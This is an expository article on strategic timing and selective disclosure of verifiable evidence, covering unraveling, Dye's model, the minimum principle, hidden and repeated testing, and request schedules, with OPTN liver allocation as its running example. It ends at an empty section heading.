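# Strategic Timing of Verifiable Evidence and the Design of Request Schedules

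## What is the problem of strategically timed evidence?

Strategic timing of evidence occurs when a person who gathers evidence for someone else's decision chooses when to test or report in order to influence that decision. He cannot forge the evidence, but he can withhold it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to predict what he will do. Mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules that lead self-interested people to produce a desired outcome, can be used to study how the decision-maker should respond, and in particular when she should demand evidence.

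Suppose a clinic has a patient waiting for a liver transplant. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the order in which patients are offered donated livers. For most patients, that order depends heavily on a score the clinic calculates from blood tests. The score, as OPTN (2024) defines it, reflects the probability that the patient will die within three months, so sicker patients rank higher. The clinic must renew the results by a deadline and may send new ones earlier. If the patient gets worse a week after the last report, the clinic can test at once and send the results the same day. If the patient gets better, the clinic can wait until the deadline to test, and if a routine blood draw shows the improvement sooner, it can withhold the results until then. Every report the clinic sends is true, but OPTN learns about improvement later than it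 learns about deterioration, so on any given day its list ranks some patients as sicker than they are.

The clinic thus hopes to send a medically bad result. "Favorable" evidence here always means evidence that supports the decision the person reporting it wants.

### Gathering and reporting

The clinic first chooses whether and when to test. If it does not test, nobody knows the patient's current condition, and the allocation rests on an old result. Too much testing is also a distortion. A clinic that gains from a high reading may test more often than anyone asked, and on dates that suit it, even when a later test would tell OPTN more about the patient's condition at the time of the decision.

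Once the clinic has a result, it chooses whether to report it. If it reports only favorable results, OPTN sees a biased selection of true results. OPTN also cannot tell whether the clinic has no new result or is hiding one, at least in a period when OPTN did not request any.

The date of the report matters too. If a clinic holds back news of a patient's recovery, a liver that arrives in the meantime may go to the wrong patient. Delay can also make old evidence look new. Kolb and Zhou (2026), in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*, mention sales "sandbagging", in which sellers wait until a later reporting period to close deals that are ready now. The recorded date of such a deal is genuine, but it does not show when the demand arose.

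It helps to distinguish gathering evidence from reporting it, because a rule can address one without affecting the other. Under the rules in OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022), a clinic that reports must submit its most recent results with the dates of the tests. It may not send last month's worse numbers when it has this week's better ones, but it doesn't break this rule by avoiding a test this week. A request with a deadline addresses both problems, because a clinic that never tested and a clinic that hides its result both fail to submit one, and OPTN can treat them alike. In practice, the patient drops to a lower score.

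### The parties and what they want

In economists' terms, the principal makes the decision and the agent gathers and reports the evidence. In the liver case, OPTN is the principal and the clinic is the agent. The state is the fact that determines which decision is right, in this case whether the patient's need is urgent enough to deserve priority.

Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026), in *When to Request Evidence?*, reduce the liver problem to a two-period model. In each period, the state is 1 if the patient should have priority and 0 if not. At the end of the second period, the principal chooses a decision x, also 1 or 0. She earns 1 if x matches the state at that time and 0 otherwise. The agent earns x. Each test costs the agent c and the principal k.

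If the patient is urgent, the principal and the agent both want x = 1. If not, the principal wants x = 0 and the agent still wants x = 1. Real transplant centers have behaved as if they had the agent's preferences. Snyder, in *Gaming the Liver Transplant System*, studied the period around March 1, 2002, when a system of fixed rules replaced one that left room for subjective judgment. Under the older system, a center could improve its chances of performing a transplant by overstating how ill its patient was. Snyder found that strong local competition among centers was associated with a greater willingness to do this.

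The 2002 change was largely in the kind of evidence that counted. Evidence is verifiable, or hard, if the agent can withhold it but cannot forge it. A laboratory value comes close to this, because the clinic can send either the true number or nothing. But a clinic can say of any patient that they "seem very ill". Game theorists call such costless, uncheckable messages cheap talk. Using laboratory numbers instead of judgment made exaggeration harder, but the clinic kept some choice over when to take the measurements.

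Commitment is the principal's ability to announce a rule in advance and keep to it when she would rather not. A promise alone does not give her this ability. In the standard illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* works through, two prisoners agree not to confess. Each still does better by confessing, whatever the other does, and nothing enforces the agreement, so both confess. A principal can face the same difficulty with her own threats. Suppose OPTN announces that a patient without a new result by Friday will get no liver that weekend. Friday passes without a result, a liver arrives, and the last report suggests that this patient needs it badly. OPTN would now prefer to overlook the lapse. A clinic that foresees this has little reason to respect the deadline.

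If the principal can commit, she can credibly announce a request schedule and a decision rule at the outset. The schedule sets when the agent must produce evidence, and the rule sets what she will decide after each possible set of reports.

An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each party, such that neither party gains by changing only its own plan. In problems about evidence the parties' beliefs matter too, and Kolb and Zhou use a definition that also requires those beliefs to follow from the plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Suppose OPTN takes every quiet week to mean that nothing has happened, while the clinic hides every improvement it finds. The clinic is doing as well as it can, but this is not an equilibrium, because OPTN's belief does not match what the clinic does. In equilibrium, OPTN may be wrong about a particular patient but not about how the clinic behaves.

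### Updating a belief

Write μ for the probability that the principal gives to state 1. When she observes something new, Bayes' rule gives her revised probability:

μ′ = μa / [μa + (1 − μ)b]

Here a is the probability of the observation if the state is 1, and b is its probability if the state is 0. Suppose half the patients with a certain history are urgent, and a warning sign appears in 60 percent of urgent patients and 15 percent of the others. Out of 200 such patients, 100 are urgent and 60 of those show the sign, as do 15 of the other 100. So 60 of the 75 patients with the sign are urgent, and the principal's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In the extreme case of a perfect test, a favorable result never occurs in state 0, so b is zero and the belief rises to 1. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez assume perfect tests, which lets them set aside measurement error and concentrate on timing.

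Silence is also an observation, so the same rule applies, but a and b now depend on the agent's conduct. If the clinic tests all patients equally often and sends every result, silence is equally likely in both states and the principal's belief does not change. If the clinic sends only favorable results, silence is more common in state 0, so the principal should lower her belief when she hears nothing. This silence belief drives unraveling, the chain of reasoning that may lead an agent to disclose nearly everything.

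### When the state changes

A patient's condition moves, so a belief needs adjusting even when no news arrives. Let ρ, the persistence, be the probability that the state stays the same from one period to the next. The state can be 1 tomorrow in two ways: it is 1 today and stays, which has probability ρμ, or it is 0 today and switches, which has probability (1 − ρ)(1 − μ). Tomorrow's belief is the sum:

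ρμ + (1 − ρ)(1 − μ)

With μ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.8, this gives 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The principal is less sure that the patient's case is urgent only because a period has passed, not because she has received evidence against it.

The distance between the belief and one half is multiplied by 2ρ − 1 each period, which is 0.6 when the persistence ρ is 0.8. The table shows how a perfect test result ages at that persistence. The last column gives the chance of a wrong decision if the principal relies on that result alone.

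| Age of result (periods) | Belief in state 1 after a favorable result | Belief in state 1 after an unfavorable result | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 46% |

After five periods, the test result is barely more informative than a coin toss. Results stay informative much longer when persistence is high. At ρ = 0.95, a favorable result that is five periods old still supports a belief of about 0.80, roughly the same as a one-period-old result at ρ = 0.8.

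Beliefs drift toward one half here because both states are equally persistent, which need not be the case. Kolb and Zhou let the state switch from good to bad at one rate, λ₁, and from bad to good at another, λ₀. The belief that the state is good then falls toward λ₀/(λ₀ + λ₁) after good evidence and rises toward it after bad evidence. If λ₀ is zero, the bad state is permanent, as when demand for a product never recovers once lost. Bad evidence then stays conclusive, while good evidence loses its value over time until it supports no confidence that the state is still good.

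A favorable result raises the principal's belief most when it is fresh. An unfavorable result hurts the agent less as it ages, provided that the state can recover and the principal can see the result's age. This alone gives the agent a reason to send favorable results at once and delay unfavorable ones.

### Why the principal cannot simply ask all the time

Frequent requests would keep the evidence current, but they take time and money. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez note that in transplantation, patients must travel to testing sites, the tests cost money, and staff must enter the results in a central system. Companies likewise spend money on reports that meet a regulator's standards, and the regulator spends money processing them.

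The table shows roughly when a request is worth its cost, ignoring for now any chance that evidence arrives without a test. A principal who relies on a result one period old errs with probability 0.2. If a correct decision is worth 1 to her, a fresh test is therefore worth 0.2, and she should not request one that costs her 0.25. When the last result is two periods old, her probability of error rises to 0.32, so the same test is worth requesting.

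So she will want gaps between requests, and the agent has discretion during those gaps. If tests are easy for him to run, he can run them without being asked, send the results that help him and withhold the rest.

A ban on unrequested reports would exclude some useful ones. Evidence sometimes reaches the agent by chance, without a deliberate test, as when an emergency admission produces laboratory results. Call this free evidence. Suppose that it arrives with probability 0.3 in a given period and reveals the current state. Suppose also that the last result, one period old, was unfavorable, that ρ is again 0.8 and that the clinic runs no tests of its own. The principal then believes that the patient is urgent with probability 0.2, and without further news she decides against priority. Under a ban, she is wrong with probability 0.2. If she accepts voluntary reports, the clinic, acting only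 in its own interest, will send free evidence whenever it shows an urgent patient. This happens with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so her risk of error falls to 0.14.

After a favorable result, by contrast, her belief is 0.8, so she grants priority unless she hears otherwise, and a clinic that happens to find evidence of recovery withholds it. By Bayes' rule, silence lowers her belief only to about 0.74, which is not enough to change her decision. The risk of error therefore stays at 0.2, as it would under a ban. Voluntary reports correct some of the mistakes that hurt the agent but none of those that favor him.

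For this reason, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez do not assume that the principal should abolish the agent's discretion. But permission to report also gives the agent a motive to test when the principal would rather he did not, and she bears part of the cost. He may need only one favorable result on file just before a period with no requests.

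## Why might an agent reveal everything, and why does that often fail?

An agent's freedom to stay silent would do little harm if the principal always knew what to conclude from his silence. The classic result on verifiable evidence gives conditions under which she does know, so the agent discloses everything even though no rule requires it. Timing plays no part in this result, because the agent already has his evidence, has one chance to report it, and decides only whether to do so.

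Economists usually credit the result to Hart and Grossman's *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (1980), Grossman's 1981 paper on warranties and product quality, and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

### The unraveling argument

Suppose that a seller, the agent, knows the quality of his product, which is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. He can prove the quality at no cost or say nothing. The buyer, the principal, pays a price equal to the quality she expects. If every seller stayed silent, she would learn nothing from silence and would pay the average, 3. But a seller with quality 4 or 5 would then rather prove it. Once the buyer realizes this, she will pay less than 3 for an undisclosed product, because the sellers with the best products no longer stay silent. The table shows the remaining steps.

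| Qualities in the silent group | What the buyer pays after silence | Who would gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Only the last row is an equilibrium. The earlier rows don't have to play out, because the buyer and seller can both reason through them before they meet. In equilibrium, the seller with quality 1 gets the same price whether or not he reveals his quality, and the buyer always pays the right price for the quality.

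Milgrom reaches the conclusion without going through the rounds. His salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity the buyer orders. He may be as vague as he likes but may not say anything false. Since he can always show all his data, he never has to accept an estimate lower than the data justify. In equilibrium, the buyer's estimates are right on average. If some salesmen got estimates higher than their data justify, others would get estimates that were too low, and they would disclose their data instead. So no salesman gets a higher estimate than his data justify, and being vague doesn't help him. If he claims that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer concludes that it does not exceed the standard by much.

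The argument doesn't require the principal to commit to anything, and commitment could prevent unraveling. If the buyer could resolve to ignore every report, the salesman would have no reason to make an informative one, and neither would gain by changing only their own plan. Milgrom rules out this outcome by requiring the buyer to act in her own interest after any report, even one she did not expect, so she cannot ignore proof that is relevant to her purchase.

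Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, name three assumptions behind unraveling: the evidence is verifiable, disclosure is free, and everyone knows that the agent has evidence. The steps above also require the buyer to know that the seller wants a high estimate. If some sellers had a reason to look worse than they are, a silent seller might be hiding quality 5. The buyer must also be able to take in all the evidence. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the seller's data, and finds an equilibrium in which he shows her the most favorable pieces and she assumes that each missing piece is no better than the worst one she has seen. The buyer also has to do the reasoning, and the seller has to expect her to.

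When all these conditions hold, the liver example from the previous section unravels in a single step. If OPTN knows that a clinic has a current, perfectly accurate result and the clinic does not send it, OPTN can infer that the patient is not urgent.

### When the agent may have nothing to disclose

The assumption that fails most easily is that everyone knows the agent has evidence. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) gives the example of a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for an academic job. The student tells employers if the journal invites a revision, but can keep quiet if it rejects the paper. Employers can't distinguish a student who hides a rejection from one who never submitted a paper or is still waiting for an answer.

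Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of doubt to explain why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea further. Milgrom's earlier model assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested dropping that assumption by making the amount of data random and unverifiable, but he did not pursue it.

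A simple case shows how much the agent withholds. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed on [0, 1], so its average is 0.5. With probability p, which does not depend on quality, the agent knows the quality and can prove it. Otherwise he has no evidence and cannot prove that he has none. The principal again pays her estimate of the quality.

An informed agent who discloses receives the true quality. If he stays silent, he receives the silence belief, here the principal's estimate of quality after silence, which is the same for every silent agent. He therefore discloses if quality is above some threshold, and withholds if it is below. Let x now stand for that threshold. Silence can arise in two ways:

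- With probability 1 − p, the agent has no evidence. Quality then averages 1/2.
- With probability px, he has evidence of a quality below x. Quality then averages x/2.

The silence belief is the weighted average:

S(x) = [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / (1 − p + px)

An agent whose quality is exactly x must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns him x, and silence, which earns him S(x). Setting x = S(x) and multiplying out gives px² + 2(1 − p)x − (1 − p) = 0. The positive solution is

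x* = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

At this threshold, the total probability of silence, 1 − p + px*, simplifies to √(1 − p).

| Probability p that the agent has evidence | Threshold x* | Probability of silence | Share of silent agents who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As p approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero and unraveling returns. The threshold rises to 0.5 as p approaches 0, because silence becomes so common that it hardly changes the principal's estimate, and an agent with evidence discloses it only if it is better than average.

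The return to full disclosure is slow, though, so a principal who is almost sure that the agent has evidence can still miss a good deal of it. When only 1 agent in 100 lacks evidence, 10 in 100 stay silent, and nine of those ten are hiding evidence. The share of all agents who hide evidence peaks at one quarter when p is 0.75, not where the principal's doubt is greatest.

At p = 0.75, the principal pays 1/3 after silence, which is what silent agents' products are worth on average. But she overpays the agents who are hiding evidence, whose quality averages 1/6, and underpays those who have none, whose quality averages 1/2. Her average squared error is 0.037, compared with 0.021 if every informed agent disclosed. The clinic with free evidence in the previous section could hide a patient's recovery for the same reason.

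A request with a deadline removes the excuse of having no evidence, if the clinic can always run the test. The request in effect raises p to 1 on that date, but p stays below 1 between requests.

Outside news can expose withholding. Jung and Kwon point out that if bad news arrives from elsewhere and managers then release information that makes it look less bad, investors can tell that the managers were holding something back. In the example with p = 0.75, a seller with a quality of 0.30 stays silent while silence earns him 0.33. If outside news lowers that to 0.20, he shows his evidence.

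Penalties for withholding evidence can make disclosure less likely. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studied a seller who owes buyers damages if he withholds an estimate of an asset's value that he had before the sale. The seller discloses less often when the damages are higher or when he is more likely to be caught. A variant of the uniform example suggests why. If p stays at 0.75 and a seller who hid evidence must refund, on average, half of what the buyer overpaid, buyers will pay more for an undisclosed product because it comes with a possible refund. A seller just below the old threshold would owe almost nothing, so silence becomes more profitable for him. The threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.39.

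The principal may also know that the agent has some evidence but not how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang 2019) considers a hedge fund that trades with internal capital before it opens to outside investors, who do not know when trading began. The manager can't pick out the good weeks, but he can cut off the start of the record. Unraveling fails here too, because however much he shows, there may have been a bad stretch before it. Yet in equilibrium, some managers disclose early losses that they could have cut. If every fund with more bad weeks than good showed nothing, investors would think so poorly of an empty record that a fund with only slightly more bad weeks than good would rather show everything.

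### The minimum principle

The threshold x* also gives the lowest silence belief that any disclosure rule could produce. This result, called the minimum principle, first appeared in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011).

In the uniform example, with p still at 0.75, suppose the agent hides every quality below some arbitrary level t, whether or not this is in his interest. If the principal knows t, her silence belief is S(t).

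| Agent hides everything below t | Silence belief S(t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

At t = 0 the silent group contains only agents without evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. As t rises, agents with low quality join the group. The average falls while each newcomer is worse than the current average and rises once newcomers are better. It is therefore lowest where the newcomer's quality equals the average, which is the condition x = S(x). DeMarzo and colleagues compare this with the textbook result that a firm's marginal cost curve crosses its average cost curve where average cost is lowest.

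More complicated rules cannot produce a lower silence belief. The silent group's average would rise if some agents below 1/3 disclosed, because the group would lose below-average members, or if some agents above 1/3 stayed silent, because it would gain above-average ones.

The proof by DeMarzo and colleagues also explains why the principal's belief after silence ends up at its minimum, although nobody is trying to minimize it. Under any rule that the principal correctly anticipates, the agent's average payment is 0.5, because her estimates are right on average. Suppose she expects him to hide everything below 0.75, and so pays 0.41 after silence, but he secretly hides only what is below 1/3. If she knew, she would pay 0.33 after silence and he would again average 0.5. Since she does not know, she still pays 0.41, and his average rises to 0.54. The agent can therefore gain by departing from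 any expectation that leaves the belief after silence above its minimum, so such an expectation can't be part of an equilibrium.

DeMarzo and colleagues describe the principle as a broad generalization of unraveling. When p is 1, the lowest belief the principal can hold after silence is the worst quality. When p is less than 1, the belief doesn't fall that far because some agents are silent for lack of evidence, but the principal still interprets silence as pessimistically as the agent's possible strategies allow.

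The principle does not depend on the uniform distribution or on perfect evidence. DeMarzo and colleagues work through an example in which an asset is either good or bad and a noisy test gives no result 2 percent of the time. The test's typical error is as large as the gap between the average readings for good and bad assets. If the asset is initially as likely to be good as bad, silence lowers the probability that it is good to 19.4 percent. About 12 percent of agents stay silent, and most of them have a result. They also extend the principle to agents who choose which test to take. Kolb and Zhou find that when evidence arrives over time, the principle holds if the evidence carries a verifiable date, but not generally otherwise.

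### When disclosure is costly

Unraveling can also fail when disclosure is costly, even if everyone knows that the agent has evidence. He may have to pay an auditor, for example, or give useful information to competitors. Guttman and colleagues trace this line of work to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983).

In the uniform example with p = 1, suppose that disclosure costs the agent c. Only agents below the threshold x now stay silent, so the silence belief is x/2. The agent at the threshold is indifferent if x − c = x/2, which gives x = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, agents with quality below 0.2 stay silent and receive 0.1. An agent with quality 0.15 knows that the principal underrates him, but disclosing would raise the principal's belief by only 0.05, which is less than the cost. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

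The minimum principle no longer holds here. If agents with quality between 0.1 and 0.2 disclosed, the silence belief would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, but each would spend 0.1 on disclosure and gain less than 0.1 in payment. Agents as a group would be better off if none could disclose. Their payments average 0.5 either way, but when disclosure is possible, 80 percent of them spend 0.1 to avoid being mistaken for the other 20 percent, so the group's average after this expense is 0.42.

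How the principal can get more evidence depends on why the agent is silent. If disclosure is too expensive, she can make it cheaper, for instance by accepting a simpler report. That doesn't help if the agent is withholding evidence because she can't tell whether he has any.

### Do people read silence skeptically enough?

All these models assume that the principal draws the right inference. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in the laboratory. In their game, a sender with private information decided whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted. They also asked senders how they expected receivers to act, and receivers about their own beliefs.

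Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling was incomplete. Their stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and strongly related to how much they withheld. Receivers also acted largely in line with their own stated beliefs, but many were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback. Withholding therefore looks more like a sensible response to receivers' lack of skepticism than a mistake by the senders.

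Full disclosure can fail even if only some receivers are credulous. Suppose in the uniform example that every seller has evidence and disclosure is free, but a fraction n of buyers treat silence as no news and pay 0.5. The other buyers know the threshold x and pay x/2 when the seller is silent. A seller who expects the average of these prices is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent at x = n/2 + (1 − n)x/2, so the threshold is n/(1 + n). If one buyer in five is credulous, sellers hide values below 0.17. If half are credulous, the threshold is 0.33, the same as in Dye's model with p = 0.75.

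It is hard to tell from sellers' disclosures alone whether buyers are credulous or rightly suspect that some sellers have no evidence. The two cases differ in whether buyers pay silent sellers what their products are worth. When half the buyers are credulous, silent sellers receive 0.33 on average for products worth 0.17, whereas in Dye's model they receive 0.33 for products worth that much. Asking people for their beliefs, as Jin and colleagues did, is therefore more informative than counting disclosures.

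The remedies differ as well. A VoxEU column argues that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. This could help credulous customers, but not Dye's principal, who already understands silence as well as anyone in her position can. The finding about feedback also suggests that experience matters. A consumer who buys a product once may never find out what the seller left out. An organization such as OPTN handles many reports and can compare them with later results, so it has a better chance of learning how bad the news behind a silence usually is.

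## What changes when the agent decides whether to look for evidence?

In Dye's model, chance determines whether the agent has evidence, but often the agent decides this himself by choosing whether to test. A disclosure rule then affects both what he tries to find out and what he reports, and the two effects can work in opposite directions.

### Free tests

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1984, published in 1985 as *Quality Testing and Disclosure*) studies a seller who can test his product at no cost. Buyers cannot see whether he has tested it. A seller who tests must publish the result if disclosure is mandatory, but may withhold it if disclosure is voluntary.

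Suppose the seller from the previous section, whose product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, doesn't know the quality until he tests it. If he obeys a duty to disclose, his silence means only that he hasn't tested, so the buyer pays the average, 3. If he tests, he receives a price equal to the true quality, which also averages 3. He therefore gains nothing on average from testing, and if he dislikes risk, he won't test and the buyer will learn nothing about the quality.

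Under voluntary disclosure, the buyer can't keep paying 3 when the seller discloses nothing. If she did, the seller could test in secret, reveal a 4 or a 5, hide anything lower, and receive 3.6 on average. She therefore pays less for an undisclosed product, and the price unravels to 1 as before. A seller who never tested would also receive 1, because he can't prove he isn't hiding a result. So the seller tests and reveals everything.

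The duty to disclose reduces testing because it removes this suspicion. A seller who dislikes risk may prefer the duty, since it lets him collect 3 without taking a test.

The result depends on a price that moves with the buyer's estimate. Suppose instead that the principal says yes if she thinks the probability of state 1 is at least 0.5, says no otherwise, and starts with an estimate of 0.6. If she says yes after silence, an agent who always wants a yes has no reason to test, so she is right not to suspect him of hiding evidence. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, makes this point about a related model. For an agent who wants a yes whatever the facts, freedom to withhold evidence encourages testing only if silence would leave him worse off.

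### Costly tests

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, weighed the cost of acquiring information against its usefulness. Some information lets someone make an asset more valuable, while foreknowledge affects the asset's price without changing what anyone can do with it.

Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, use the example of a house that may have underground water beneath it. The seller can hire a surveyor to find out, and if the ground is dry, the owner can build an office building. Suppose that wet and dry ground are equally likely, that the house is worth 60 if wet and 100 if dry, and that a buyer who knows it is dry can add 20 to its value by building. The seller can charge the buyer's full valuation. The survey adds 20 half the time, so its expected value is 10.

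Under a duty to disclose, the house sells for 80 without a survey. With a survey, it sells for 120 or 60, an average of 90. The seller therefore gains 10 on average from the survey and will order it only if it costs less than 10, which is the right decision for the two parties together.

Under voluntary disclosure, the seller can hide a bad survey. Finding dry ground, which happens half the time, raises his price by at least 40, whatever price between 60 and 80 the buyer pays when he shows her nothing. The survey therefore raises his price by at least 20 on average, so he orders it even if it costs 12. The buyer expects this and pays only 60 if he shows her nothing. After paying for the survey, he is left with 78 on average, compared with 80 under a duty to disclose.

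Shavell agrees with Matthews and Postlewaite that sellers test more when they are free to withhold the results, but they differ on whether this is desirable. When tests are free, more testing gives the buyer more information. When tests are costly, sellers may spend more on them than the information is worth, and Shavell concludes that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. He reaches a different conclusion for buyers who investigate. A mining company that had to reveal a promising survey before buying the land would have to pay the owner for the minerals it had found, so it might not survey at all.

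Voluntary disclosure also may not reveal everything when tests cost money. In the uniform example, suppose half the sellers can test for 0.05 and the other half would have to pay 0.6. Only the first half test, and buyers can't tell the two groups apart. Sellers who have tested then hide every quality below 0.41, as in Dye's model with p = 0.5, except that p now results from the sellers' own choices.

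Bar-Gill and Porat show that the case for a duty to disclose weakens if sellers know something about quality before they test. A seller who suspects a water problem may skip the survey and hope buyers assume he found it too expensive. A seller with a better house may order a wasteful survey so that buyers don't suspect him of hiding a problem. The extra testing under voluntary disclosure can then be worth having, for example when survey costs differ among sellers. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, also find that voluntary disclosure can be better for society, because a firm will spend more to learn about its product's dangers if it may keep the results private.

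The right to withhold is also fragile. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that a buyer could ask, "Did you investigate and get bad news?" If the law requires a truthful answer, voluntary disclosure becomes a duty to disclose.

### Repeated tests in secret

Each of these sellers runs at most one test, and the test is always accurate. If a test can be wrong, the agent can repeat it until he gets the result he wants.

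Suppose that the two states are equally likely and a test is right 80 percent of the time. If the principal knows that the agent ran one test and it was favorable, she believes that the state is 1 with probability 0.8. Now suppose that he could have run up to three tests in secret, stopping at the first success and showing only that. In state 1, he fails three times with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so he has a success to show with probability 0.992. In state 0, he fails three times with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so he has one with probability 0.488. By Bayes' rule, the principal's belief is

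0.992 / (0.992 + 0.488) ≈ 0.67

This figure averages over three situations she can't distinguish. Of 100 such agents, 50 succeed at the first attempt, 16 at the second and 8 at the third. If she could see the failures too, her belief would be 0.8 for the first group, 0.5 for the second and 0.2 for the third.

In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) asked how many tests the agent will choose to run if only cost limits him. He decides after each result whether to continue. Each failure makes him more pessimistic about the state, and therefore about the next test. In the example, his chance of success is 0.50 on the first test, 0.32 after one failure and 0.24 after two. With further failures it falls toward 0.20, the chance of a false success in state 0. He stops when the chance of success no longer justifies the cost of another test. The table applies their model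 to the example, assuming one success is enough to get him the decision he wants.

| Value of the decision to the agent, in test costs | Most tests he will run | Belief after he shows a success | Belief after he shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 to 3.12 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3.13 to 4.24 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 4.25 to 4.77 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 4.78 to 4.94 | 4 | 0.63 | Below 0.01 |
| 5 or more | No limit | 0.50 | Does not arise |

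Even in state 0, a success takes only five tests on average, so an agent who values the decision at five tests or more never gives up, and his eventual success is worthless as evidence.

The principal can respond by demanding more successes. Suppose the decision is worth six test costs to the agent and the principal requires two successes. If his first test fails, the expected benefit of another is 0.92 test costs, less than the cost of running it, so he stops. If his first test succeeds, he needs only one more success and will keep testing until he gets it, whatever the state. She therefore sees two successes exactly when the first test succeeded, and her belief is 0.8. The second success adds no information, but requiring it helps because it deters the agent from continuing after an early failure.

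So the same evidence is more persuasive from someone with less at stake. Felgenhauer and Schulte give the example of a small environmental group, which can persuade with findings that would not be enough from a large firm. They also suggest that cheaper computing has led journals to expect more supporting checks from researchers. Appendices made up about 6 percent of an average paper in *Econometrica* in 1985 and 21 percent in 2009, though papers can grow for many other reasons.

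Raising the standard doesn't always work. If the principal can take in only a few results and the agent's stakes are high, no standard she can set will stop him from testing until he meets it. If tests are free, no number of successes will persuade her.

Matthews and Postlewaite found the opposite for free tests, because no amount of testing could give their seller proof of a quality that the product lacked. An agent with a noisy test can eventually get any favorable result he needs by repeating it, provided the errors are independent from one test to the next. If a patient's unusual chemistry causes the same error in a blood test every time, the clinic gains nothing by running it again.

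A rule like OPTN's, which requires reports to contain the latest results, does not prevent this kind of selection, because an agent who stops at his first success is reporting his latest result.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on a related form of selection. Senders had a pool of verifiable evidence and chose which pieces to show, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. Because the senders already had their evidence, though, the experiment does not show whether people stop testing when the theory predicts.

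### What changes when the principal can see the tests

If the agent must register each test before running it, the principal knows how many results to expect. She can then tell a first-attempt success from one that followed two failures. She can also tell when he is withholding a result, because she knows that he ran the test. But he may respond by running fewer tests.

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, compared research that the principal can observe with research that she can't. The agent decides at the outset how much to do, and secrecy can make him do more. Suppose that he is paid the principal's belief in state 1, that the prior is one half, and that a test costs him 0.1 and is right 80 percent of the time. If she can see his tests, his payment averages 0.5 however many he runs, so he runs none. If she can't see them and expects none, a single test raises his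 payment to 0.8 half the time, and otherwise he can hide the result and still be paid 0.5. The average gain of 0.15 exceeds the cost of the test, so he would run it, and she would be wrong to expect none.

In Henry's equilibrium, the principal works out how much research the agent will do and assumes the worst about any result he doesn't show. The agent therefore does all the research she expects and shows her every result. He is worse off than if she could watch him, because he does extra research only to avoid suspicion. She is better informed, and if the extra research is valuable enough, a duty to disclose does harm by discouraging it. Felgenhauer and Schulte stress that full disclosure here depends on the agent fixing the amount of research in advance. If he instead decides after each result whether to continue, she can work out his plan but not how many tests he ran.

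The agent may also choose which test to take. DeMarzo and colleagues find that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, finds the same when a test often produces no evidence. As the test becomes more reliable, the pass mark may rise or fall, depending on whether the principal can see the agent acquiring the evidence.

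Registration can also push a researcher from selective reporting into fraud. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, modeled a researcher who can fake a result at a cost and who values publishing a false claim less than a true one. With one set of costs, and the same prior and accuracy as above, he runs up to four tests and gives up if all of them fail. If registration limits him to one test, he fakes a success when it fails. He can't test again, and after one failure he still gives his claim a 20 percent chance of being true, just enough to make faking worth its cost. After a second failure, the chance would be too low. Under the one-test limit, every claim therefore gets published, true or false. Because results can be faked, the model goes beyond verifiable evidence. It also assumes that the editor accepts every favorable result, although an editor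 who expected fraud might not.

### When hidden testing serves the principal better

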